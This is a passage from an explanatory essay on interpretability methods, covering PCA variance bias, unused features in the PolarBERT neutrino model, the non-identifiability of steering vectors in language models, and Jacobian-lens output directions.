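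The example proves that a system can compute correctly without any readable features, but it isn't evidence that trained networks do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses and suggest that practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats. A classifier couldn't keep its answer encrypted through the penultimate layer, because the final layer has to read the class with a dot product.

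Lampinen and colleagues argue that the gaps in variance bias the conclusions people draw from PCA and similar methods, whether or not the gaps themselves count as biases. They have some sympathy with the view that they don't, on the grounds that parity is a different kind of function from copying a bit and that a feature's variance has real consequences, such as the size of the push needed to flip an output. They don't consider these methods useless, since the easy feature on the plot does affect the output, but they worry that other features may affect it too.

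Interventions only partly solve this, because researchers usually choose what to change by looking at the same plots. A strong push along one direction can also override other features that normally contribute, so that direction may appear to control the output alone.

### Information that a network holds but hardly uses

The opposite mistake is to assume that a network uses everything its features contain. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a model that processes flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the path head uses them to estimate the neutrino's direction of travel.

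They looked for physical quantities in these 256 numbers with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 1,024. One direction was active for bright events with little noise and distinguished them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Other directions were active for noisy events.

The path head barely used these directions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the path head's error would be. They removed the physical directions from the features and measured the effect on both heads. The last column gives the factor by which the average prediction changed, where the prediction is expressed as one plus the error in degrees.

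| Removed from the features | Change in the path head's error | Factor for the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, low-noise direction | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| 194 directions more active on low-noise events | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| 135 directions more active on noisy events | −0.01° | 0.92 |

For comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the estimated path by about 56°. Removing the directions in groups also tests whether one direction could have stood in for another. The results held in three of four repetitions with newly trained autoencoders. In the other, removing the low-noise group changed the path by about 10° because the group included a direction that the autoencoder needed to reconstruct the features properly.

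The information about brightness was probably left over from earlier training. The model had learned to predict the total light in each event before it learned to estimate paths. A probe could recover this total with an R² of 0.997 before the training on paths and 0.960 after it.

Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on the output. A scatter plot of PolarBERT's features coloured by brightness would be the same for both heads, although only the second head depends much on the bright, low-noise direction.

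To find what the path head does respond to, the researchers calculated how sensitive its output was to small changes in each of the 256 numbers and combined the results over many events. A single axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity. None of the validated physical directions had an absolute cosine above 0.15 with this axis, and two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have one of about 0.06. The axis was much closer to the first two principal components, with cosines of 0.62 and 0.52, so a PCA plot would have shown a good part of it.

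### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Even a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique direction. The penultimate layer of the parity network has 64 dimensions, and the network's two outputs depend on at most two of them. Adding a vector from the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 62, to the vector that flips the parity gives another vector with exactly the same effect on the outputs.

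Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's features at some layer to change its behaviour. If J is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the features on the logits, and J v₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ then change the logits equally, to a first approximation. This requires J to have a null space, meaning directions it maps to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The algebra alone doesn't guarantee a vector that has no effect on any prompt.

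Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and compared how strongly the outputs showed the trait. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Steering vectors computed by difference of averages and by PCA also had similar effects, although the cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

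These results are weaker than the title suggests. Similar trait scores don't mean the outputs are the same. In Qwen, adding the random vector moved the logits about as far as steering itself had (118 and 113 for truthfulness). Two vectors could also get similar scores because neither changes the trait much. In a test with different kinds of prompt, the difference was not negligible, reaching about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness.

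Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions with almost no variance and estimated from this that 86% to 94% of the feature space has no effect on behaviour. They acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions are the ones that J maps to zero. Salfati's results for GPT-2 show why it isn't safe to assume that low-variance directions have no effect.

Despite these objections, the basic point holds wherever a model has invisible directions. If adding a "truth" vector makes a model accept false statements, some part of that vector affects the answer. The rest may do nothing, and another vector with the same effective part would work equally well, so the experiment can't identify one direction as the cause.

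### Plotting along directions that affect the output

One alternative is to plot samples along directions chosen for their effect on the output instead of their variance. This works well in the parity network. If the axes are the weight vectors of its two outputs, each sample's coordinates are its two logits without the biases. The network classifies every test sample correctly, so the samples must fall into four separate groups, one for each combination of easy bit and parity, however much extra variance the easy feature has.

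It also removes the uncertainty about invisible directions at the last layer when each output is a separate yes-or-no answer, because the weight vectors then have no invisible part. But such a plot shows little beyond the network's answers. The two small parity networks would look identical on it, although they compute parity in different ways. Seeing how they differ requires plots of earlier layers, where the weight vectors no longer apply directly.

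In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic describe a way to find directions at earlier layers that are relevant to the output. For each layer, their Jacobian lens calculates how a small change in the features affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. Multiplying the average by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the features along the direction for "fake", for example, makes the model more likely on average to produce that word, now or later.

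These directions can matter much more than their variance suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that combinations of up to 16 of them captured a median of 6% to 7% of the variance of the vectors for particular concepts, but that this part had a larger effect than the rest in the task tested.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Because there are more token directions than dimensions, the same feature vector can be written as many different combinations of those directions. A direction relevant to the output can still mix several correlated properties, as the directions in the lie detectors do.

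Measuring the effect of small changes can also miss features that back each other up, because changing only one of them may have no effect.

A direction that matters on average may not matter for the sample someone wants to explain. In PolarBERT, a single axis accounted for 98% of the path head's total sensitivity but a median of 0% of the sensitivity for individual events, because a minority of events dominated the total. For the head that predicts errors, the main axis captured a median of 77%. Calculating the sensitivity for each sample separately avoids the problem, but every sample then has its own axes, so one plot can no longer show them all.
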